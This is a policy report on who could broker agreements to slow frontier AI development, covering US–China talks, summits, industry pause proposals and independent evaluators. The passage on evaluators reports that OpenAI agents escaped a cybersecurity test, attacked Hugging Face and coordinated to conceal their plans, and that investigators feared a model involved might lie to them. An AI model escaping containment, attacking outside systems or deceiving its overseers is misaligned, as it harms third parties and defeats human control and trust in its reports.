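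In the Beijing statement, only two months before the Geneva talks, leading Chinese scientists publicly endorsed limits meant to prevent a loss of control over AI. Chinese officials at the talks still treated that danger as theoretical. The experts' agreement did not carry over to their governments, at least not quickly. Xi has since spoken repeatedly of keeping AI under human control, and the scientists may have contributed to that. But Mythos and the OpenAI hacks came in between, and either could have had more influence than any dialogue.

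### The Singapore Consensus, 2025

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting of more than a hundred people from eleven countries, timed to coincide with a large machine-learning conference that many of them were attending. Participants included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua, and staff from several governments' AI safety institutes. The organisers circulated a draft and revised it in response to comments, much as the chair of a diplomatic conference works from a single negotiating text.

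The result, published in May as the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, divides the work into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems once they are in use. It highlights research that rivals could share without giving up an advantage. A better test for whether a model is deceiving its operators, for instance, would help both American and Chinese developers.

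Singapore has little power to reward or punish the United States or China, but it has good relations with both. American warships use its naval base, and China is its largest trading partner. It also chose the subject well. The document recommends research, not a halt to any training run, so a company or laboratory could support it and give up almost nothing. The closest precedent is the work of the seismologists whom Sweden helped to organise in 1976, which mattered because governments eventually wanted it. Research on AI safety will help a future negotiation in the same way only if it includes methods for checking compliance that both sides trust.

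### The summits

Two series of summits have brought many more governments together. One began at Bletchley Park in England and covers AI in general, and the other began in The Hague and covers military AI. None of the texts the summits have produced is binding.

| Meeting | Host | United States endorsed? | China endorsed? | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague, February 2023** | Netherlands, with South Korea | Yes | Yes | Call to action on military AI |
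| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | Britain | Yes | Yes | Declaration on the risks of the most capable models |
| **Seoul, May 2024** | South Korea and Britain | Yes | No | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion |
| **Seoul, September 2024** | South Korea, with others | Yes | No | Blueprint for military AI |
| **Paris, February 2025** | France and India | No | Yes | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
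| **A Coruña, February 2026** | Spain | No | No | Principles for military AI |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | India | Yes | Yes | Declaration on wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation |

The hosts' leverage came mainly from choosing whom to invite, since being left out was embarrassing. Britain invited China to Bletchley over objections from some of its own politicians, and China signed the declaration of general principles. The next day, without China, Britain and a smaller group of friendly governments and companies agreed on plans for testing new models. Britain also commissioned an international scientific report, chaired by Bengio, which has probably outlasted the declaration. In Seoul the following May, sixteen companies made voluntary safety pledges.

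Who signed seems to have depended more on the change of government in Washington and the wording of each text than on the host's ties. China endorsed texts in Britain, France and the Netherlands, all American allies, but refused twice in South Korea, another ally. The United States refused in Paris and accepted in New Delhi. Seven meetings are too few to rule out an effect of the host, and governments can refuse a non-binding text for minor reasons.

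At the A Coruña meeting in Spain, the United States and China declined to endorse a set of principles that included human responsibility for weapons that use AI. Nine months later in Shenzhen, if Bessent's account is right, their leaders promised each other something similar. The two governments may have declined in Spain because they disliked other principles on the list, or because they were unwilling to let a conference of 85 countries set rules for their armed forces. The direct talks produced a promise that the conference did not, although, unlike the principles, it was not written down.

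### The United Nations and rival institutions

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States sponsored one on safe and trustworthy systems, and China sponsored one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and neither resolution placed limits on anyone.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of forty experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. They are among the few people who have done a mediator's work on an AI text that both the United States and China accepted. They got consensus partly by limiting what the new bodies could do. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policies, and neither body may address military AI. But when the assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the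 United States was one of two countries to vote against them.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. It is open to all UN members, and companies and civil society can take part. The General Assembly asked the co-chairs only for a summary of that session's discussion, so delegates had no treaty text to negotiate. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The UN can give a proposal legitimacy, but this has limited value with a government that rejects the UN's role. Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reports.

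China has also become a convener. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The organisation can reward developing countries by offering them a share in the technology, but the United States would hardly accept it as a neutral forum. The G7, a group of rich democracies, invited AI executives to its June 2026 summit at Évian in France, but China is not a member and would hardly accept the group as neutral either.

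Europe has gone furthest towards binding rules. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, after talks chaired by Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official. The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed. The treaty requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how powerful a model anyone may train, and it exempts national defence. China took no part in the negotiations. A chair from a small country helped allies reach a binding agreement on principles they largely shared, which is far easier than getting two rivals to slow down.

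### Do the two powers need a mediator?

Washington and Beijing have shown that they can reach agreements on AI by talking directly. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the two countries must lay the foundation for a global conversation about AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists talks on military AI and a leaders' summit among its opportunities and next steps. The leaders have since discussed AI risks and military AI in person.

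Adding a third party also has drawbacks. Each government would worry that a mediator might leak what it learned about that government's models. If Fey and Ramsay are right, a mediator would also need information of its own to improve on direct talks about each side's resolve. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by The Straits Times, attributes some of the recent progress to Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead, which gives him more freedom to approve talks. That confidence did not come from a mediator, and a mediator could not restore it if China caught up.

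But the two governments have so far agreed on things that required them to give up little. Neither wants a computer to start a nuclear war, and an incident channel restricts nobody. Chan himself calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If the easiest subjects go to direct talks, the selection effect applies here too, and the success of those talks is weak evidence that they would produce a ceiling on training runs.

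A neutral venue could help to separate AI from other disputes. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China, and he has handled both AI and tariffs with the same Chinese vice-premier in the same months. Export controls came to dominate the Geneva talks in 2024, and new chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Technical officials meeting regularly in a third country might get further, because their work would not depend on the timing of summits. Politics could still disrupt that work, as the end of the START inspections shows.

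The case for a mediator is stronger for first proposals. If Sullivan is right that Beijing suspects a trap in any limit the United States proposes, Beijing might consider the same limit more fairly if it came from Singapore or a group of scientists. Kennedy used U Thant in this way in 1962. On the American side, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in human-level AI as it claims. A mediator would need its own evidence about Chinese training runs to settle that question, because passing on Chinese assurances would not be enough.

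Other countries' consent also matters. Some make essential chips or the machines that produce them, and others could host a data centre for a developer trying to avoid a limit. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Two powers that negotiated alone might not discover this objection until after they had signed, much as Castro's objection surprised the superpowers in 1962. A third party that invited more countries could raise the objection earlier, but the talks would be slower, and delay does more harm with AI than it did with the law of the sea.

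Both arguments can hold if the United States and China bargain directly over what each would give up, while others supply drafts, evidence and the consent of third countries. The test-ban talks worked roughly this way, although nobody planned it.

### Why there is no success rate

Nobody can say how often mediation of AI disputes succeeds. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need to count the attempts to mediate binding limits on AI development and the limits that resulted. None of these talks produced a binding limit, but Britain, Singapore and Switzerland did not try to mediate a limit on training runs. Counting their meetings as failures would make mediation look useless when it has hardly been tested.

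Both powers endorsed three of the seven summit texts, but counting signatures is an imperfect measure because a host can get more of them by asking for less. The public record of private efforts may also be incomplete. The Shaikh Group's meetings went unreported for months, and other efforts may never have been reported, including attempts at real mediation that one government turned down.

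## Disputes that involve AI developers

Some disputes over the pace of AI will be between two developers, or between a developer and its own government. A company answers to the courts and regulators of the country where it is based, whereas most parties that mediators deal with in wars answer to no court. This difference changes what a mediator can do.

### What changes when a company is a party

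A party to mediation is free to refuse the terms, but a company has less of this freedom when the mediator is its home government. If the White House proposes terms to two American developers, each has to consider what the government might do to it later, even if no official has made a threat. The government may also be writing rules for the industry and buying its products. A developer might well hesitate to tell such a mediator about a safety failure, because the disclosure could lead to an investigation or the loss of a contract.

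Developers have some influence over the government too. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have given federal agencies access to the most advanced models for 90 days before release. A consultant quoted by PPC Land says Trump put off signing it after objections from industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. In the order he signed in June, Trump asked for only a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

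Competition law is a further obstacle to deals between rival companies. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown by developers as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions, such as one for joint research, protect developers only partly.

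Antitrust law also makes some of a mediator's ordinary methods risky. Carrying offers between the parties, as a cardinal did for Chile and Argentina, may be illegal when the parties are competing companies. Someone who tells one developer that its rival will delay a training run if it does the same may be helping them form an illegal agreement, and American courts have held go-betweens liable for this in other industries. An official's approval is not enough to make such a deal legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up prices and argued that the government knew about it. A mediator between American developers would therefore probably need legal authority as well as the developers' consent.

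### Who has leverage over developers

Several kinds of organisation could penalise a frontier developer for refusing an agreement. The table's judgements about who would accept these organisations as mediators are tentative, because hardly anyone has tried using them in that role.

| Who | Leverage over a developer | Would rival firms see it as fair? | Would foreign states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Home government** | Laws, contracts, export controls | Only if it treats them alike | A rival state would not |
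| **Chip makers** | Supply of scarce chips | Doubtful where they invest in one of the firms | China would not, since American export law binds Nvidia |
| **Cloud companies** | Computing power, often money too | Unlikely, as the largest also build models | Unlikely |
| **Investors** | Further funding, sometimes votes | No, if they profit when one firm wins | Unlikely |
| **Large customers** | Orders they can move elsewhere | Perhaps, if they buy from several firms | Depends on the customer's country |
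| **Outside evaluators** | Information and reputation only | Several firms have accepted one | Untested |

The organisations with the most leverage over AI developers have the weakest claim to be impartial. Amazon and Google both rent computing power to Anthropic and own stakes in it, and Google also competes with it. If either cut off a developer that broke an agreement, the other parties would ask whether it was enforcing the agreement or helping its own investment. Suppliers may not want this role either. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has said that a company unsure of a product's safety should not release it, which leaves the decision with each developer, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

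Investors' leverage depends on how badly a developer needs money, which can change quickly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A profitable company can more easily ignore an individual investor, but going public brings in many new shareholders who may dislike a slowdown.

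### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The most serious dispute of 2026 between a developer and its home government concerned military use. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026, the department demanded the right to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

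Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to agree. Hegseth threatened to use a law on defence production to compel the company, or to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, adding that no military contractor could do business with the company. Taken literally, that ban would have covered the cloud companies on which Anthropic depends.

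Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly about the dispute. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Courts could decide whether the government had acted legally, but they could not write a contract that both sides would accept.

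Some people tried to calm the dispute, but none seems to have been a mediator whom both sides accepted. Reuters reported in March that several of Anthropic's investors wanted a compromise and had contacted people in the administration. The investors had some leverage over the company but little over the department. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff he hoped to ease the tension, but OpenAI was negotiating for the same kind of work and announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline.

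Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer. If he was right, a mediator acting as formulator might have found wording that Anthropic could accept too. Critics replied that OpenAI's terms depended more on the department's own reading of the law, which Anthropic had refused to rely on.

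The department had enormous leverage and still did not get Anthropic's consent, although thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees with Amodei that the clash hurt the company considerably. The episode also matters for international talks, because the Chinese government has little reason to rely on an American developer's promise to restrict military use if the US government can punish the company for keeping it.

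### Proposals to slow down together

By summer the industry was discussing its own commitment problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for a coordinated way to pause. In July 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the companies wanted the option to slow down and a third party's support when the time came.

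In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

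He wanted a mediator for the second step. A passage quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) suggests that the US government should "mediate or at least enable these discussions" for antitrust reasons. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver.

The other chief executives were less united than they sounded. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the plan to his company's call for an industry standards body. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities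 from the public. None of the three specified a ceiling or a delay in these replies, so a mediator would still have had to find out what each was willing to limit.

Sacks, by then chair of Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that they had a duopoly at the frontier and didn't need anyone's permission. Competition law does allow a company to slow down on its own, but the two would still face a commitment problem, and neither could promise the other anything without risking a lawsuit.

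Other critics distrusted the plan because of who proposed it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a burden Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors. Karpf asks why a company should help set the pace of a race it is winning. As with American proposals to Beijing, the same terms might be received better if they came from someone who would not profit from them.

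Anthropic slowed down somewhat on its own. On 30 November it announced that it had postponed the main training run of its next model from November until January at the earliest, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it to help build a stronger one. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind all frontier developers. The difference may be because a developer will accept a longer wait when its rivals must do the same, or simply because Anthropic was cautious about a new procedure.

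By the time of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was asking for more than mediation. He set out principles for legislation, including tests by a government body or licensed auditors, and power for the authorities to block a model's training, internal use or release. Such an authority could solve the commitment problem among American developers by compelling them, but it could not compel Chinese developers.

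### The White House accord

Trump did bring the American rivals together, though not to discuss pace. On 29 September he and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its name uses the term he had ordered federal agencies that day to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". The two-page text calls for four layers of control in each company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board.

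Every signatory has business with the federal government, which probably made the invitation hard to refuse. But the accord doesn't limit training or release, and it creates no new legal requirement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so the companies' audits may not be comparable. The signatories agreed to meet regularly on standards and conceded that the measures might one day become law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

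The White House thus acted as a convener and perhaps a mediator, but did not offer to be a guarantor. It was also not neutral about how fast AI should be developed. At the signing, Trump described a race with China in which there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A government that holds this view can broker promises about safety checks, but developers would have reason to doubt that it would enforce a slowdown. Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators two weeks before the accord, and OpenAI had followed, so the signing added less than the list of signatories suggests.

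### Evaluators as intermediaries

An embedded evaluator is mainly a verifier, but one that worked inside several rival companies could also carry information between them. It could confirm to each company that the others were keeping a promise, without revealing how their models worked. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, includes a version in which one auditor tests several developers' models and all of them pause if any model fails. The closest thing to such an auditor is METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it internal models and unpublished information for a risk report in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

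The breach at Hugging Face in July tested whether people would trust an evaluator that depends on a company for access. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited in a team to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) identifies the team as two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

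OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company restricted it to the week of the attack, although the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months. The investigators could not read all the records and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

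The investigators depended on OpenAI for access, which restricted what they could examine but does not seem to have made them lenient. Their 91-page report embarrassed OpenAI by describing how roughly 700 agents had coordinated and tried to conceal their plans. The timeline of the attack that Hugging Face published was a useful check because the company did not need OpenAI's permission to read its own logs.

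Sacks objected to METR for a different reason, its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that METR's funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. If METR does lean towards Anthropic, OpenAI had invited an evaluator sympathetic to its main rival. By Kydd's reasoning, this could have helped OpenAI, because praise from such an evaluator would be hard to dismiss. OpenAI's supporters could more easily reject its criticism as biased, but Sacks's post did not dispute any of METR's findings. In Carnevale and Arad's experiment, fair conduct made up for a mediator's ties, but it may do so less well with observers who have a political interest in the result.

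Evaluators' access terms improved in the autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI had initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

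The right to object matters because it affects an evaluator's incentives. Suppose an evaluator values continued access at 10, and being exposed for hiding a serious finding would do 30 worth of damage to its reputation. If publishing the finding would end its access, the evaluator expects to gain by hiding it whenever the chance of exposure is less than one in three. Open disputes about redactions make exposure more likely. A legal right of access would remove the company's threat to end access, unless the company could choose a different evaluator.

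At present, AI developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company they assess. More than 100 researchers went further in a letter described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier developers and no payment that depends on their findings.

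Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also engaged, may struggle to meet the first condition if it helps clients adopt the models it assesses. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation work but says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, whereas The American Conservative describes that sum as Anthropic's payment to Accenture.

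Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also stops the evaluators embedded at Anthropic from comparing developers, as an intermediary would have to do. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model designs from them partly because they may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work. One solution would be for a separate team at each developer to tell a joint body only whether that developer had kept to the agreed limit.

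### The Bangladesh Accord

The clothing industry has already shown that rival companies can submit to an inspector none of them controls. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, brands including H&M signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories.

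The Accord's leverage over the factories came from the brands' orders. Each brand had to make its suppliers admit inspectors and carry out repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused. Leverage over the brands came from the law. A union could take a complaint to the Accord's steering committee and then to binding arbitration, and could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award. In 2016 the union federations began two arbitration cases in The Hague. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

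The Accord's impartiality came from shared control. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, supplied a neutral chair. The ILO could not punish a brand, but governments, employers and workers all sit on its governing body, so neither brands nor unions could easily claim that the other side controlled it. The chief inspector could not be an employee of a brand, a union or a factory. Brands paid for the inspections according to how much they bought, but no brand could pick its own inspector or suppress a report.

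The Rana Plaza disaster made the brands willing to sign. Unions had offered a similar agreement before it, and only two companies had signed. Even after the disaster, Walmart and Gap set up a separate scheme that did not give unions an equal say. One weakness of the Accord was that factory owners, like Castro, had no vote on inspections of their own property. Many owners came to resent the Accord, and after a long legal and political struggle, a Bangladeshi body with factory owners on its board took over the inspections in 2020.

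In AI, chip and cloud companies could take the brands' role by refusing computing power to developers that turned inspectors away. They would have less leverage than the brands, because a brand can replace one factory among thousands, while a cloud company has few customers as large as OpenAI or Anthropic and may own part of one. AI also lacks an obvious counterpart to the unions, which had their own reasons to enforce the deal and the right to do so. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have no right to enforce a deal of this kind.

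The governance would be easier to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund by a fixed formula and let a board they did not control assign evaluators and set deadlines for publishing reports. Competition law would probably be less of an obstacle to this than to a joint limit on training, because the developers would be sharing evaluators without agreeing to produce less.

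## Choosing brokers for an AI agreement

The Bangladesh Accord divided the work of chairing, inspecting and enforcing among several bodies. An agreement on advanced AI would probably need a similar division, so it makes sense to identify what is blocking agreement before choosing who should broker it. Any recommendation has to be inferred from wars, experiments and treaty conferences, because nobody is known to have mediated a binding limit on AI.

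### Matching the broker to the obstacle

| Obstacle | What a broker must supply | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| **No acceptable venue** | A convener that neither side loses face by visiting | A party objects to one host but accepts another |
| **Disbelief about the other side's limits** | Evidence from a source that the doubting side trusts | A party thinks the other is bluffing about what it would refuse |
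| **Fear of later cheating** | A verifier, and a guarantor if detection alone will not deter | Both sides like the terms, but neither believes the other will keep them |
| **A quarrel over shares** | Someone who can compensate the side that gives up more | Both sides expect compliance, but one thinks the terms favour the other |

Parties sometimes hide their real objection. A government that wants no limit at all may find it easier to complain about the venue. A mediator can test such a complaint by removing its cause. If a government that rejected Geneva also rejects Singapore and Nairobi, it probably never cared about the venue. Some obstacles are too expensive to remove as a test, but the mediator can privately ask each side whether it would agree without them. For example, would it accept the proposed ceiling on training runs if inspectors could see into every large data centre? If it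 says no, it has some other objection, perhaps to the ceiling itself. A party that says yes may be bluffing, but it will find it awkward to refuse once the inspectors are available.

The United States and China have little trouble finding places to meet. In 2025 their trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. A government that offers them only a venue therefore adds little.

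Disbelief is harder to deal with. Someone trying to convince Washington that Beijing will make no further concessions should be close to Washington, since a party has most reason to believe a warning from its own side. But that person must also know something about China that American intelligence does not, and few friends of the United States have such knowledge.

A dispute over how to divide the gains from an agreement may not need a rich mediator, because few third parties could offer the United States or China as much as the two can offer each other. Suppose a ceiling is worth 25 to each power in reduced danger, but the leading power would lose 30 in advantage and the other power 10. The leader would end up 5 worse off and would refuse, while the other would gain 15. Any transfer worth between 5 and 15 from the follower to the leader would leave both better off. China could offer critical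 minerals, over which it has near-monopolies. If the United States had to compensate China instead, it could offer chips, though China could later use them to exceed the limit. American officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

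The obstacle can also change during the talks. Once negotiators have agreed on each side's share, they will start to worry about cheating, which did not matter while there was no deal to break. They may then need a different or additional broker.

### The candidates

The table's judgements about acceptability are tentative. They apply to talks between the United States and China over limits on training runs, and some candidates would be more acceptable for talks on easier subjects.

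| Candidate | Ties to each power | Leverage | Acceptability | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switzerland** | Trades heavily with the US; free-trade agreement with China | Little | Good as a convener | Hosted US–China talks on AI and trade |
| **Singapore** | Security partner of the US; China is its largest trading partner | Little | Good, but weakening | Singapore Consensus; Trump–Kim summit of 2018 |
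| **United Kingdom** | Close American ally; uneasy relations with China | Expertise in testing models | China might accept it in a team | Bletchley summit |
| **Gulf states** | Buy American chips and host American forces; sell energy to China | Money, energy, data-centre sites | Fair, though they want to build AI themselves | Qatar over Gaza and Iran |
| **Netherlands, Japan, South Korea** | American allies with large sales to China | Chip-making machines, memory, materials | Poor with China | South Korea hosted two AI summits |
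| **European Union** | Disputes with both over trade; most members are American allies | Market access, binding rules | Poor with both | Coordinated the 2015 Iran nuclear talks; failed in Cyprus |
| **United Nations** | Both powers have a veto in the Security Council | Legitimacy | Good with China, poor with the Trump administration | U Thant in 1962; new AI panel |
| **Holy See** | Full relations with the US; has long recognised Taiwan instead of Beijing | Moral standing, mostly among Catholics | Poor with China | Beagle Channel |

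None of these candidates is close to Beijing, so they could not form a balanced team by themselves. Pakistan could fill the gap. It is a long-standing partner of China, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, and a mediator that the Trump administration accepted in the war with Iran. It has little expertise in advanced AI, but its main job would be to explain American proposals credibly to Beijing.

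Switzerland is the most obvious convener. It will host the next general AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, 2026). Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations, and sponsors will not be allowed to exert undue influence on the event (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*). At the UN's dialogue in July, a Swiss minister called for a process open to companies and civil society as well as governments (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026), which would suit talks that include developers. But a Swiss official called the country a bridge between the Global North and the Global South (NDTV, *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India*), and that divide is not the most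 important one for a limit on training runs.

Swiss neutrality also has limits. In 2022 Russia rejected Switzerland as a go-between with Ukraine because the Swiss had adopted the European Union's sanctions. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, and did not agree to reduce it until three months later. A mediator whose exports depend on one party's goodwill may hesitate to tell that party that its terms are unreasonable.

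The Gulf states have more to offer, but they also have a stake in the terms. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), and is building large data centres with American partners. A low ceiling on training runs could make those data centres less valuable, so the Emirates would be biased towards a high one, whatever their view of the two powers.

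The European Union is unusual among the candidates because it has binding power over developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty places that regulate advanced AI but have no frontier developer. Of these, only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The EU could therefore help enforce an agreement, but American developers and the White House already resent its rules, which would hurt it as a mediator.

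The Holy See would struggle to repeat its success in the Beagle Channel dispute, because the Chinese government does not need Catholic support. It could still help win over public opinion in Latin America or parts of Africa if governments there resisted a limit on AI.

### Pressure on third states to choose

Third states have found it harder to stay neutral between the two powers since December 2025, when the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supplies of minerals, chips and AI models. Singapore signed the founding declaration, which its digital ministry describes as non-binding, alongside Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea (MDDI, 2025). By June 2026 the group had 24 members, including the Netherlands, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).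 The article names 21 of the members, and Switzerland is not among them.

Membership in Pax Silica is weak evidence of bias. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that critics have called the group unfocused and non-binding. But at its June meeting, 35 governments signed a statement on AI that commits them to "pro-innovation" regulation, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". A country that signed the statement could still mediate an agreement to limit training runs, but the parties might wonder whether it wanted them limited.

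China's rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization followed in July. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*.

In August Reuters obtained a US State Department draft letter addressed to the 35 governments. The Reuters report, carried by The Indian Express as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, quotes the draft as saying that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official said that "you can't have it both ways". Reuters could not find out when the department planned to send the letter or whether it would change the wording first. In Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble*, a Chinese trade scholar accused Washington of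 wanting to split the world market in two.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the draft letter never names China. The letter's warning could therefore also apply to countries that build something independent of both powers, such as a joint inspection body run by Singapore and Japan. A partner of the United States thinking of mediating would now probably ask Washington's permission, which would give China reason to doubt the mediator's independence. This is so even though the letter may never have been sent and the United States itself agreed in September to a dialogue on AI with China.

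The chip-licence rule of November affects Singapore more directly. Suppliers now need an American licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the US Commerce Department considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American companies operating in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere that would give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. The department published the rule on 19 November, with immediate effect, according to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*.

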